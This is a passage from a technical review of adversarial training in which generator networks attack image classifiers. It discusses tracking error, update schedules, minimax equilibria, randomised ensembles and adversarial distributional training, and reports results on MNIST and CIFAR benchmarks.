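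Comparison with a fixed attacker gives better evidence that adaptation helps. Ensemble adversarial training uses adversarial examples made on pre-trained models that never change. Wang and Yu's version used FGSM and PGD examples from one undefended model. Under white-box PGD, the resulting classifiers had 0.00% accuracy on MNIST, 2.74% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 11.35% on CIFAR-10, while classifiers trained with the generator had 87.09%, 37.97% and 44.28%. The two methods differ in more than adaptation, but a classifier that only has to resist unchanging examples can, like the linear classifier, change its weights until those examples no longer fool it.

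The generator's design mattered much less. Wang and Yu trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against generators that received the image, random noise or only the label. The label-only generator can produce just ten patterns at a time, one per class. The classifiers' accuracy under white-box PGD ranged from 33.38% to 37.70%, and the one trained against the label-only generator scored highest. Wang and Yu conclude that step sizes and numbers of updates seem to matter more than architecture. Their main experiment supports this, since its classifier reached 44.28% with what appears to be the same generator design that gave 33.38% here.

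The update schedule may also explain why Wang and Yu's image-only generator helped at all, while the naive attacker of Jiang and colleagues left its classifier with 0.01% accuracy. The naive attacker was updated once per classifier update, without a penalty, and Jiang and colleagues report that unstable training severely hurt it. The two experiments also used different networks, and only Wang and Yu trained on unaltered images as well, so the comparison cannot isolate the schedule's effect.

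### Update schedules and learning rates

In a simultaneous update, the trainer computes both gradients at the current weights and then changes both networks. One backward pass can supply both gradients, but the generator's gradient is computed against a classifier that changes in the same step. In an alternating update, the trainer changes one network before computing the other's gradient. If the trainer changes the generator first, the classifier trains on perturbations fitted to its current weights, but this requires another pass.

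Setting different learning rates for the generator and the classifier can achieve some of what extra updates do. *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier* (Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud, 2023) extended Wang and Yu's method and set the generator's rate at 0.0002, twice the classifier's, so that the generator could capture the gradient of the classifier's current state. Jiang and colleagues kept their attacker's rate constant and cut the classifier's tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90. For the last ten epochs, the classifier's rate was a thousandth of its starting value, which should make the classifier far easier to follow.

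Tracking error also depends on how training starts. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of game-playing and control agents, describes a scheme that first trains the attacker to convergence against an already trained agent, so the error starts low. In Wang and Yu's method, both networks start untrained.

Attackers that use current gradients need far fewer updates. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* trained a generator to choose the starting point for an FGSM step, updating it once for every k classifier updates. Robustness rose as k went from 1 to 20 and fell slightly between 20 and 40. At k = 20, this generator received one hundredth as many updates per classifier update as Wang and Yu's did on CIFAR-10. Less generator training can still reduce robustness, though, since giving the generator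 more iterations each time improved it, especially early in training.

Jia and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in LAS-AT, whose strategy network only chooses settings for PGD:

| Classifier updates per strategy update | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.71% | 1,378 minutes |
| 10 | 53.89% | 432 minutes |
| 20 | 53.53% | 418 minutes |
| 40 | 54.29% | 365 minutes |
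| 60 | 53.85% | 333 minutes |

Their text states the ratio the other way round, but the falling times only make sense if the strategy network gets fewer updates. Accuracy varies by less than a point and shows no trend, so using somewhat outdated PGD settings has little effect on it.

When the learned-start generator saw only the image and not the image's gradient, it stopped helping late in training. The classifier trained with it had 36.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 0.00% at the last one. This generator ended up no more useful than a random starting point, which gave 37.07% and 0.00%. With the gradient alone, accuracy was 44.26% at both checkpoints, and with both image and gradient it was 48.52% and 47.91%. The image-only generator may have failed partly because it lagged behind the classifier, but the random start failed in the same way and has no weights to go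 out of date.

*The Power of Many* (2025) trains a generator against a classifier that it re-initialises at random at the start of each epoch and keeps frozen until the next. The generator therefore has to find patterns that work on many sets of weights rather than adapt to one. The method then freezes the generator and uses it as a fixed image transformation when training other classifiers. This avoids the work of updating the generator as those classifiers change, but the generator cannot adapt if they learn to resist the transformation.

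### Forgetting earlier attacks

As φ follows the classifier, the generator may lose the ability to produce perturbations that worked earlier. Tracking error concerns only the current θ, so it does not include this forgetting. The forgetting matters if the classifier, no longer trained on the old perturbations, becomes vulnerable to them again. A generator with no tracking error and no amortisation gap would return to an old perturbation as soon as it became the most damaging one. A lagging generator leaves the classifier unprotected until it catches up, and the two networks can cycle.

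Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for 100, 200 and 300 epochs against a pair of generators that received the sign of the classifier's gradient. Longer training raised accuracy under FGSM but slightly lowered it under 100-step PGD, with larger declines at larger perturbation budgets. After 100 epochs, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 45.6%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the generator settled on one FGSM-like direction, the classifier learned to handle it, and the gradient became too saturated for the generator to find another. That would resemble the linear generator stuck near its cap, but they did not test this explanation. The same pattern could also arise without the generator lagging if the loss surface became more curved, because one-step perturbations would then miss more of the worst cases. The pattern looks like a mild form of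 catastrophic overfitting.

One could test directly for forgetting by saving the generator at regular intervals and running every saved version against the final classifier. If an early version fooled the final classifier more often than the last version did, the classifier would either have lost its resistance to the early version or never have acquired it. Running the early version against intermediate classifiers would show which. Neither Wang and Yu nor Zhao and colleagues report such a test. As a possible remedy, Wang and Yu propose combining generators that adapt with examples from fixed models, so that some old attacks stay in the training data.

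### Whether keeping up costs as much as PGD

A generator update requires a pass through the classifier, as a PGD step does, plus the generator's own computation. If a generator needs ten updates to keep up with one classifier update, ten-step PGD uses less computation and has no amortisation gap.

Based on the running times Jiang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD takes as long as roughly 4.5 to 6.4 generator updates per classifier update. One update of the naive attacker per batch added about 187 seconds to an epoch, and ten-step PGD added about 1,204. If the naive attacker's update used its own pass through the classifier, each further update would add another 187 seconds, which gives the higher figure. If it shared the classifier's pass, a further update could add up to 294 seconds, the length of the whole epoch with the naive attacker, which gives the lower figure.

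Wang and Yu's five updates fall within that range, before counting the gradient penalty. They used a different generator, so this doesn't measure their training time. But on MNIST, their 25 generator steps took more passes than ten-step PGD and produced a less robust classifier. The objection is largely right for image-only generators.

The learned-start method uses a generator that reads the classifier's gradients and needs only occasional updates. Apart from those updates, training takes three passes per image, two for gradients and one to update the classifier. Ten-step PGD training takes eleven. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier took 83 minutes with the learned start and 265 with PGD, and the best checkpoints had 48.50% and 48.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, respectively. Two-step PGD took 77 minutes and reached 44.47%.

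### Measuring the lag

Tracking error can in principle be measured by copying both networks at regular intervals during training, freezing the copied classifier, and training the copied generator until the loss stops rising. The increase in loss is a lower estimate of eₜ, because the extra training may miss the best φ. Training some new generators from scratch would help reveal cases in which the copied one was stuck.

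Wang and Yu made half of this measurement at the end of training. They froze their CIFAR-10 classifier and trained a new image-only generator against it, which lowered accuracy from 91.08% to 53.68%. A generator of the same design lowered the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy by only four points. They do not report the other half, the classifier's accuracy under the generator from the joint training. If that was also near 54%, the generator had kept up and the classifier could not resist it, but if it was near 90%, the generator had fallen far behind.

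The learned-start experiments recorded the attack's success rate throughout training, including the intermediate steps that Wang and Yu left out. This rate measures the strength of the current generator, L(θₜ, φₜ), but there was no retrained generator to compare it with, so a falling rate could mean either that the generator was lagging or that the classifier was becoming more robust.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured how far a generator lags behind a changing classifier. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time-series classifiers, proves that the generator's shortfall depends on its approximation error and the remaining optimisation error. These correspond closely to the amortisation gap and the error from incomplete training, but the theorem assumes a fixed classifier.

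*NetGuise* (2026) lets both sides change. Its generator disguises network traffic so that a censor's classifier lets it through. In each round, the experimenters train a new generator from scratch against a substitute for the censor, then train a new censor on data that includes the generator's output. On the paper's measure of evasion success, the censor won back 19.6% in the first round, 10.4% in the second, 5.6% in the third and 3.3% in the fourth. Retraining the censor helped less each round against a generator that was also retrained. Full retraining in every round removes most of the lag that a continuously updated generator would have, so these figures describe a contest in which the attacker has all the time it needs.

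## Who moves first, and whether the contest settles

Even if a generator has no tracking error, and so always gives its best response to the current classifier, training can fail to produce a robust classifier. Each classifier update is a response to the current generator, and the two can keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. The right goal for training depends on which side has to choose first.

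As before, L(θ, φ) is the average loss that the generator g_φ causes on the classifier f_θ. If the defender fixes θ first and the attacker then picks the best φ for it, the lowest loss the defender can secure is the minimax value. If the attacker has to fix φ first, the highest loss it can secure is the maximin value:

$$\text{minimax} = \min_\theta \max_\phi L(\theta,\phi), \qquad \text{maximin} = \max_\phi \min_\theta L(\theta,\phi)$$

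Choosing second is never a disadvantage, so the maximin value cannot exceed the minimax value. A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair (θ*, φ*) at which neither side can do better by changing alone. If one exists, the maximin and minimax values are equal and the order of play makes no difference.

A deployed classifier's weights stay fixed while an attacker studies them, so the defender has in effect moved first. White-box security therefore requires the minimax solution. The maximin solution applies when the attacker has to commit to a generator before seeing the classifier. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, treats the order of play, and whether the game repeats, as key to understanding adversarial examples in practice. Even the minimax solution over generators does not guarantee the lowest worst-case loss R(θ), because the best generator may still have an amortisation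 gap.

### A game without a saddle point

Suppose the defender can choose between two classifiers and the attacker between two attacks. Each classifier fails completely against one attack and resists the other. The table lists the losses.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 1 |

If the defender starts with A, the attacker's best response is attack 1. The defender then switches to B, the attacker to attack 2, and the defender back to A. This cycle never ends, even though the attacker always chooses the best attack on the current classifier. If the defender commits to a classifier first, the attacker can always cause a loss of 1, so the minimax value is 1. The maximin value is 0, because the defender can avoid all loss when the attacker commits first.

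Randomising closes this gap. If the defender uses A with probability p, attack 1 causes an expected loss of p and attack 2 a loss of 1 − p. The defender minimises the larger loss by setting p = 0.5, which makes both 0.5. An attacker who picks each attack half the time also guarantees an expected loss of 0.5, so the two values now agree. The defender gains from randomising only if the attacker must choose an attack without knowing which classifier will handle the image, though the attacker may know the probabilities.

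Gradient steps do not find this solution either. If q is the probability of attack 1, the expected loss is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When the trainer updates p and q simultaneously with step size η, the squared distance from the saddle point grows by a factor of 1 + 4η² at every step, until a probability reaches 0 or 1. With alternating small steps, p and q circle the saddle point without approaching it. The average of p over a long run approaches one half, but averaging the weights of two neural networks does not produce a random choice between them, so the defender would have to keep both networks and choose between them at random.

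Deep networks add another difficulty, because gradient training may stop at a point where no small change helps either side but a large one would. Hamm and Mehra point out that alternating gradient steps search for such local saddle points, which may be neither minimax nor maximin solutions.

### Why varied attacks can help

If the defender can also choose a classifier C that has a loss of 0.4 against either attack, C has the lowest worst-case loss. But a defender who only answers the latest attack never chooses C, because either A or B has a loss of 0 against that attack. Against an equal mix of both attacks, A and B each have a loss of 0.5 and C has a loss of 0.4, so training on the mix leads to C.

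A trainer could produce such a mix by giving the generator random noise as an input, or by keeping past generators and continuing to train the classifier on their output. Noise alone may not be enough, because a random mix never does more damage to a fixed classifier than the worst single perturbation, so training the generator only to maximise the loss does not make its attacks varied. Keeping past generators avoids this problem but takes memory and extra computation.

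The choice of classifier also depends on how the trainer combines the stored attacks. If C lost 0.6 to each attack, an equal mix would favour A or B, whose average loss would be 0.5, although either can lose 1. Training on whichever stored attack is currently most damaging would still favour C. Hamm and Mehra propose an objective of this kind, which minimises the largest loss over several types of attack, but they did not test it because of the computation it needs.

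### Eighty rounds of attack and retraining

Hamm and Mehra observed a similar cycle on MNIST. They attacked a classifier with FGSM, retrained it on an equal mix of unaltered and adversarial images, and repeated this for 80 rounds. They also trained two classifiers continuously, one with an added penalty, updating the FGSM examples along the way. The table gives error rates at a cap of 0.3, which corresponds to 0.15 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 because their pixels range from −1 to 1. The first three columns use stored examples from earlier rounds, and the last uses FGSM on the classifier itself.

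| Classifier | Round 1 examples | Round 2 examples | Round 80 examples | FGSM on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.3% | 56.6% | 8.7% | 98.3% |
| After round 1 | 1.5% | 89.2% | 8.0% | 89.2% |
| After round 2 | 84.1% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 76.4% |
| After round 80 | 35.2% | 11.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Continuous, no penalty | 13.0% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Continuous, with penalty | 6.2% | 14.4% | 4.5% | 3.6% |

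Retraining on the second attack undid the defence against the first, raising the error on round 1 examples from 1.5% to 84.1%. Saved attacks also revealed a weakness that the latest attack missed. After 80 rounds, the classifier resisted FGSM on its own gradients but still mislabelled 35.2% of the round 1 examples. At a cap of 0.4, the corresponding errors were 3.1% and 68.8%.

The result also suggests that the defended classifier's gradients may be obfuscated. The round 1 examples were made against a different classifier, yet they did more damage to the defended one than white-box FGSM did. Athalye and colleagues list a transferred attack beating a white-box attack as one sign of obfuscated gradients. The two continuously trained classifiers show the same sign to a lesser degree.

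The same procedure did not produce this forgetting on CIFAR-10 over 40 rounds. At a cap of 0.05, the error on round 1 examples was 42.5% after the first round, 42.2% after the second and 37.0% after the fortieth. The final classifier was weaker against new attacks, with an error of 58.8% on FGSM examples generated against it. Repeated retraining therefore does not always lead to cycling.

### The sensitivity penalty

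Hamm and Mehra's penalty comes from taking the order of play seriously. A defender who moves first should count the attacker's reply φ*(θ) as part of the consequences of choosing θ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the resulting loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \nabla_\theta L + \left(\frac{\partial \phi^*}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi L$$

Ordinary co-training uses only the first term. The exact reply is hard to compute, so Hamm and Mehra replace it with a single gradient step from the current φ. The second term then becomes the gradient of the same penalty that Wang and Yu add to the classifier's objective. For FGSM attacks, Hamm and Mehra penalise the gradient with respect to the image instead of the generator's weights.

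The penalty covers only one step ahead, so it cannot account for a jump to a distant and more damaging attack, such as the switch from attack 1 to attack 2.

### Gradient attacks against network attacks

Hamm and Mehra also trained classifiers against an attack network, a generator with three fully connected layers of 300 units that takes the image and its label as input. They tested each finished classifier with FGSM and with an attack network trained for that classifier. The table gives the error rates, with each cap in brackets.

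| Classifier | MNIST (0.3), FGSM | MNIST (0.3), network | MNIST (0.4), FGSM | MNIST (0.4), network | CIFAR-10 (0.08), FGSM | CIFAR-10 (0.08), network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 68.5% |
| Trained on FGSM, with penalty | 3.6% | 100.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% | 46.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained on network, with penalty | 11.6% | 1.8% | 7.9% | 36.4% | 77.5% | 26.6% |
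| Trained on network, no penalty | 15.8% | 3.2% | 33.4% | 89.7% | 77.1% | 25.8% |

Hamm and Mehra's comparison lists FGSM errors of 14.4% and 22.1% for the FGSM-trained MNIST classifier, which are higher than the errors in the table. These figures match the classifier's highest errors on stored examples from any round, so the table uses the errors that Hamm and Mehra report separately for FGSM run on the classifier itself.

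On MNIST, training a classifier against the attack network gave it considerable protection from FGSM, but training against FGSM gave it no protection from the network. Hamm and Mehra conclude that the network attacks partially include the gradient attacks. Their CIFAR-10 results do not support this. The classifier trained against the network still mislabelled 77.5% of images under FGSM, only 4.8 percentage points fewer than the undefended one. The attack network was also weaker than FGSM against the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, perhaps because it has to produce a perturbation of 3,072 values from a layer of only 300 units.

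On MNIST at a cap of 0.4, the penalty reduced the error under the network attack from 89.7% to 36.4%. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Each classifier is at best a minimax solution for the type of attack it trained against. These comparisons also include no many-step search, so the true worst-case errors may be much higher.

### When the order stops mattering

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, study the attacker who moves first. The attacker never sees or queries the target classifier and knows only the class ℱ it belongs to, such as a particular architecture. The generator receives an image x, its label y and random noise z, and trains together with a stand-in classifier from that class:

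$$\max_g \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(g(x,y,z)), y)\right]$$

The best generator turns the data into the set of images on which even the best classifier in ℱ has the highest possible loss. Bose and colleagues prove that this maximin value equals the minimax value if four conditions hold:

- The loss is a convex function of the classifier's output.
- The distance that defines the perturbation budget is convex.
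- The generator can be any measurable function within the budget, with no limit from its architecture.
- The class ℱ is convex, so averaging the outputs of two classifiers in it gives another classifier in it.

The proof treats the generator as a probability distribution over altered images. The expected loss is linear in that distribution, so under the convexity conditions, a classical minimax theorem allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped. In the two-by-two game, the class of classifiers is not convex because it does not contain an average of A and B. The class of all measurable functions is convex, as is the class of all linear classifiers on fixed features.

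For linear classifiers with a per-pixel cap of ε, Bose and colleagues give the saddle point explicitly. With labels of 1 and −1, the best weights w* minimise the logistic loss with each example's margin reduced by ε‖w‖₁. If no weight is zero, the generator's best output for an image x with label y is x − yε·sign(w*), which applies the same shift to every image of a class. This generator needs no noise, but they expect that an equilibrium generally requires a random generator.

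Neural networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex class, because averaging two networks' outputs usually requires a larger network. Bose and colleagues suggest that networks can approximate the equilibrium, but they do not prove it, and they call the convergence of gradient training in such a game an open problem. Their theorem establishes that a saddle point exists among unrestricted generators, but the proof does not show that co-training reaches it.

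Bose and colleagues tested their generator on classifiers it had never seen. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03125, it raised the error of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network from 12.9% to 21.6%, while the best competing transfer attack reached 17.2%. White-box PGD with 20 steps raises that network's error to about 54%. One would expect an attacker that commits first to do less damage, but the difference does not measure the gap between maximin and minimax, because the generator trained with classifiers that had no defence. Bose and colleagues leave training robust classifiers this way to future work.

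### Randomised classifiers

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that a two-class game has no saddle point if neither side randomises and the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images. The penalty may depend on how many images the attacker moves or how far it moves them. Such an attacker moves only images it can push to or across the decision boundary. Once these have left the strip next to the boundary, the defender does better by relabelling the strip, after which the old attack is no longer the best one.

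This proof depends on the penalty on the attacker. Pinot and colleagues describe a case without the penalty in which the attacker moves every image the full distance towards the boundary and the defender cannot improve by moving the boundary. This is a saddle point, so the theorem does not show that ordinary adversarial training lacks one.

Their second theorem starts with any fixed classifier, the best attack on it, and the best classifier against that attack. Choosing randomly between the two classifiers, with suitable probabilities, gives a lower worst-case loss than using the first alone, after subtracting the attacker's penalty. The construction resembles fictitious play, in which each side responds to the mix of its opponent's past choices. It requires an exact best attack and an exact best classifier, which deep learning does not provide.

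In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Pinot and colleagues, a mixture of two classifiers had 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for a single PGD-trained network. This seemed to confirm the benefit of mixing, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the attack was too weak. The attack followed the gradient of the average loss over both classifiers, which can lead to a perturbation that fools neither.

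Suppose a defender picks one of two classifiers at random with equal probability, and an attacker can move the image a distance of at most 1. One classifier fails if the image moves 0.9 in one direction, and the other fails if it moves 0.9 in a perpendicular direction. Following the average gradient moves the image diagonally, only 0.71 in each direction, and fools neither classifier. Moving it the full distance in one of the two directions fools one classifier, so the mixture errs half the time. An attack that goes through the classifiers one by one avoids this mistake. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the mixtures were less robust under that attack than a single adversarially trained network. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for such mixtures to help.

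Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and drop the penalty on the attacker. In their example, half the data lie at 0 with label −1, a quarter at −1 and a quarter at 1, both with label 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier gives label 1 only to points below −0.5, the other only to points above 0.5. Under attack, each classifier mislabels every point. Choosing between them at random with equal probability lowers the error to 3/4, because the attacker can fool only one classifier at a time on the points at 0, as in the two-by-two game, though it can still fool both on the rest.

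Mixing these two classifiers helps in the example, but a classifier that always answers −1 has a worst-case error of only 1/2. A better fixed classifier can make the mixture unnecessary, as C does in the extended game.

Meunier and colleagues prove that the minimax and maximin values are equal when the defender can use any probability distribution over classifiers and the attacker any distribution over allowed perturbations. The loss must be bounded and satisfy a weak continuity condition, which they show holds for the error rate of networks with continuous activation functions. Unlike Bose and colleagues' theorem, this one does not need a convex class, because randomising over classifiers replaces averaging them. The defender can therefore come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, but may need a mixture of many classifiers to do so.

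Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the mixture, which chooses the probability of each classifier in a fixed, finite set. With two classifiers and losses between 0 and 1, the best mixture found in 800 rounds is guaranteed to be within 0.1 plus twice the attack's error of the optimum. But every round requires a nearly exact worst-case attack, which is usually NP-hard to compute.

For deep networks, they alternate between PGD training and updating the probabilities, a method that has no guarantee. On CIFAR-10 this improved robust accuracy by a little over one point over a single network, and training two networks took about four times as long. They evaluated the mixtures with a version of PGD adapted to randomised classifiers, so Dbouk and Shanbhag's criticism may also apply.

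### Can a network represent the ideal attack?

These equilibrium theorems place no architectural limit on the attacker. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack and Convergence of Adversarial Training* (Haldar and Song, 2023) examines how closely a neural network can match such an attacker. It starts with an idealised PGD that takes infinitely small steps, following the gradient uphill from each image within the budget until it stops. The resulting perturbation is a function of the image and label. It changes smoothly within regions where the search leads to the same peak and can jump at their borders, much as the best perturbation jumps at zero in the earlier one-dimensional example.

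Haldar and Song state that this is the best possible attack if the loss is smooth enough and has finitely many flat points that are far enough apart. Their proof checks the standard conditions for a constrained maximum, but a local maximum also satisfies these. The search can therefore end on the lower of two peaks, as PGD can in that one-dimensional example. The theorem's ideal attack is better understood as an ideal local search.

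Their approximation theorem shows that a large enough ReLU network can come arbitrarily close to this function, except on a small set of images near the jumps. If d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, the bound on that set shrinks as the network's size to the power −1/d. With d = 20, halving the bound takes a network about a million times as large. The theorem therefore suggests that the amortisation gap to this local search can be made small in principle. It does not show that a practical generator achieves this, that gradient training finds the right weights, or how quickly those weights must change when the classifier does.

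Haldar and Song also prove that the trained classifier's loss approaches the best achievable worst-case loss as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes a nearly optimal attack network for every possible classifier, and a classifier that is nearly optimal against those attacks. To make training practical, they replace these conditions with a Nash equilibrium between one classifier and one attack network, arguing that the solution of a zero-sum minimax problem is such an equilibrium. This argument fails for the two-by-two game when neither side randomises, because the game then has a minimax solution but no equilibrium.

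In their experiments, the two networks train together, each updated once per round, on two-dimensional toy data and two small regression datasets. On the toy data, the classifier's loss under attack approached that of a PGD-trained classifier, but on two of the four datasets the attack network caused fewer misclassifications than PGD.

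## Does a learned attacker bring training closer to the worst case?

Calling adversarial training with a generator "tighter" can mean that the generator finds a higher loss than PGD does at the classifier's current weights, and so comes closer to R(θ). It can also mean that the finished classifier has a lower worst-case loss than PGD training would have given it. Either can be true without the other, and the two cannot be told apart from training logs, because each run records only the loss that its own attacker causes on its own classifier.

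An argument that leads from the stronger attack to the more robust classifier needs three premises:

1. At equal cost, an adapting generator finds a higher loss than PGD.
2. A perturbation with a higher loss gives a better gradient for updating the classifier.
3. Better gradients produce a more robust classifier.

### Whether a generator finds a higher loss

Xiong and Hsieh come closest to measuring this. They took four CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained with a different adversarial method, and recorded the loss after every step of a ten-step attack. Their learned optimiser produced a higher loss than PGD and the L2LDA generator at every step, with the largest lead in the first few. All three attacked the same weights for the same number of steps. But the classifiers were already trained, and using the learned optimiser in training had roughly doubled the training time, so equal steps did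 not mean equal computing time.

The results of Dong and colleagues allow a rough comparison between generators that output the whole perturbation and attacks that compute few gradients. Their retrained generators were slightly weaker than 20-step PGD on defended classifiers, but computed only two gradients per image. The PGD-trained classifier kept 58.30% accuracy against FGSM, which computes one gradient, and 50.46% against the distribution generator. Across the four defended classifiers, the generator lowered accuracy by 7.7 to 12.1 points more than FGSM did. An attacker limited to two gradients per image would therefore probably do better with a trained generator, although Dong and colleagues did not test two-step PGD. They trained these generators against frozen classifiers. Nobody has reported the same comparison during co-training, when tracking error would weaken the generator's attacks.

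### What Danskin's theorem guarantees

Adversarial training treats the perturbation as fixed while it updates the classifier, and Danskin's theorem states when this is correct. Let L(θ, δ) be the loss on one image under perturbation δ, and Ψ(θ) the highest loss over the allowed set. The set must be compact, which the cube of allowed perturbations is, and the gradient with respect to θ must vary continuously with θ and δ. Then the rate at which Ψ changes when the weights move in a direction v is

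$$\Psi'(\theta; v) = \max_{\delta^* \in D(\theta)} v \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta^*)$$

where D(θ) contains every perturbation that reaches the maximum. If there is only one, its gradient is exactly the gradient of the worst-case loss.

When two or more perturbations tie for the worst case, training on only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose perturbations a and b both reach the maximum loss, and their loss gradients with respect to two of the classifier's weights are (3, 1) and (−2, 1). A small step of size η against the gradient for a lowers the loss under a by 10η but raises the loss under b by 5η, so the worst-case loss goes up. Training on a mix of 40% a and 60% b gives an average gradient of (0, 1), and a step of size η against that gradient lowers both losses by η.

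Exact ties may be rare, but near ties cause the same problem once a step is large enough, and Mądry and colleagues found many loss peaks of similar height around each image. Suppose an attack finds b, and the loss under b is 99% of the maximum, which is reached under a. A step against b's gradient still raises the loss under a by 5η. A much weaker perturbation with a gradient close to (3, 1) would give a better update. The theorem supports the second premise only for an exact maximiser. It does not imply that, of two imperfect attacks, the one with the higher loss gives the better gradient.

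Under the same conditions, a generator with the best φ gives the gradient of the highest loss that a generator of its design can cause. This loss is lower than R(θ) by the amortisation gap, and its gradient may point in a different direction from that of R(θ). Neither Xiong and Hsieh nor Dong and colleagues report how closely the weight gradients from their attackers match those from a very thorough search.

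### Minimising a lower bound

L_A(θ) is the average loss that attack A finds, and g_A(θ) = R(θ) − L_A(θ) is its gap from the worst-case loss. Lowering L_A lowers the worst-case loss only if the gap grows by less than L_A falls. L_A is a lower bound on R, so even a very low L_A does not guarantee a low worst-case loss. When Dong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM examples, it had 79.86% accuracy under FGSM but 0.12% under 20-step PGD. A classifier trained with feature scattering had 70.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 37.45% under an attack that steers the network's internal features towards those of an image from another class.

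What would help is a small gap at the end of training. Let θ_A be the weights that minimise L_A, and θ* the weights that minimise R. Then

$$R(\theta_A) = L_A(\theta_A) + g_A(\theta_A) \le L_A(\theta^*) + g_A(\theta_A) \le R(\theta^*) + g_A(\theta_A)$$

The finished classifier's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most the attack's gap at the finished weights, whatever the gap is at other weights. Minimising L_A favours weights at which attack A finds few adversarial examples, so the final gap can be far larger than the gap on classifiers trained another way. An attacker's success against those classifiers is therefore poor evidence of how well it will work in training.

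The bound is also only an upper limit, so an attack with a larger gap can still lead to a classifier that is as robust as one trained with a smaller-gap attack, or more robust.

### Adversarial distributional training

Dong and colleagues ran the fullest test of a learned attacker in training. Their method, adversarial distributional training (ADT), replaces the single worst perturbation of each image with a probability distribution pᵢ over allowed perturbations:

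$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{p_i} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_i}\left[L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i)\right] + \lambda H(p_i) \Big), \qquad H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\left[\log p(\delta)\right]$$

The entropy H grows as the distribution spreads out. Without it, the best distribution would put all its probability on the worst perturbation, and ADT would become ordinary adversarial training. With λ above zero (Dong and colleagues use 0.01), the best distribution is more spread out, which lowers its average loss.

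The per-image version searches for a separate distribution for each image. It draws a standard normal number r for every pixel value and sets

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \tanh(\mu + \sigma r)$$

so the search has to find a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the 3,072 values. At each of seven steps it draws five sets of noise, averages the gradients, and moves μ and σ uphill. That takes 35 gradients per image, compared with seven for the PGD training in the same experiment, and makes an epoch nearly five times as long.

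For one pixel value, each draw contributes the following estimate of the entropy:

$$-\log p(\delta) = \frac{r^2}{2} + \frac{\log 2\pi}{2} + \log \sigma + \log\left(1 - \tanh^2(\mu + \sigma r)\right) + \log \epsilon$$

The log σ term rewards a wide distribution. The tanh term falls steeply as the perturbation approaches its cap, so the entropy also pulls the attacker away from the flat ends of the tanh.

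The distribution generator learns to produce perturbations instead of running this search separately for each image. In training, it draws one perturbation per image and takes one gradient step to raise the classifier's loss, while the classifier takes one step to lower it on the same batch. The noise-input generator has no formula for its density, so its entropy cannot be calculated. Dong and colleagues instead train another network to recover the input noise from the perturbation. This network can succeed only if different noise produces different perturbations, and how well it succeeds gives a lower bound on the entropy. The generator is trained to raise that bound.

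Danskin's theorem does not cover ADT directly, because the set of all distributions need not be compact. Dong and colleagues extended it to distributions whose densities are bounded and cannot change arbitrarily fast. They showed that the distributions built from μ and σ meet these conditions if both parameters stay within fixed limits, but could not prove the same for the noise-input generator.

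### How robust the classifiers were

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The column for six attacks counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all six. The last column comes from a second experiment, which used a larger classifier and the training settings from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), including early stopping and a better-chosen penalty on large weights.

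| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | Six attacks combined | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 100 steps, improved settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 48.26% | 49.40% | 54.20% |
| Distribution optimised per image | 86.89% | 50.56% | 51.69% | 55.01% |
| Distribution generator | 87.82% | 50.04% | 51.26% | 54.58% |
| Noise-input generator | 88.00% | 49.81% | 51.23% | 54.43% |

In the main experiment, the two generators beat PGD training by 1.78 and 1.55 points and trained nearly twice as fast. They also beat it on CIFAR-100, by 2.38 and 2.31 points, and on SVHN, by 1.62 and 0.75. The per-image version was the most robust on all three datasets, so amortisation saved time but reduced robustness somewhat.

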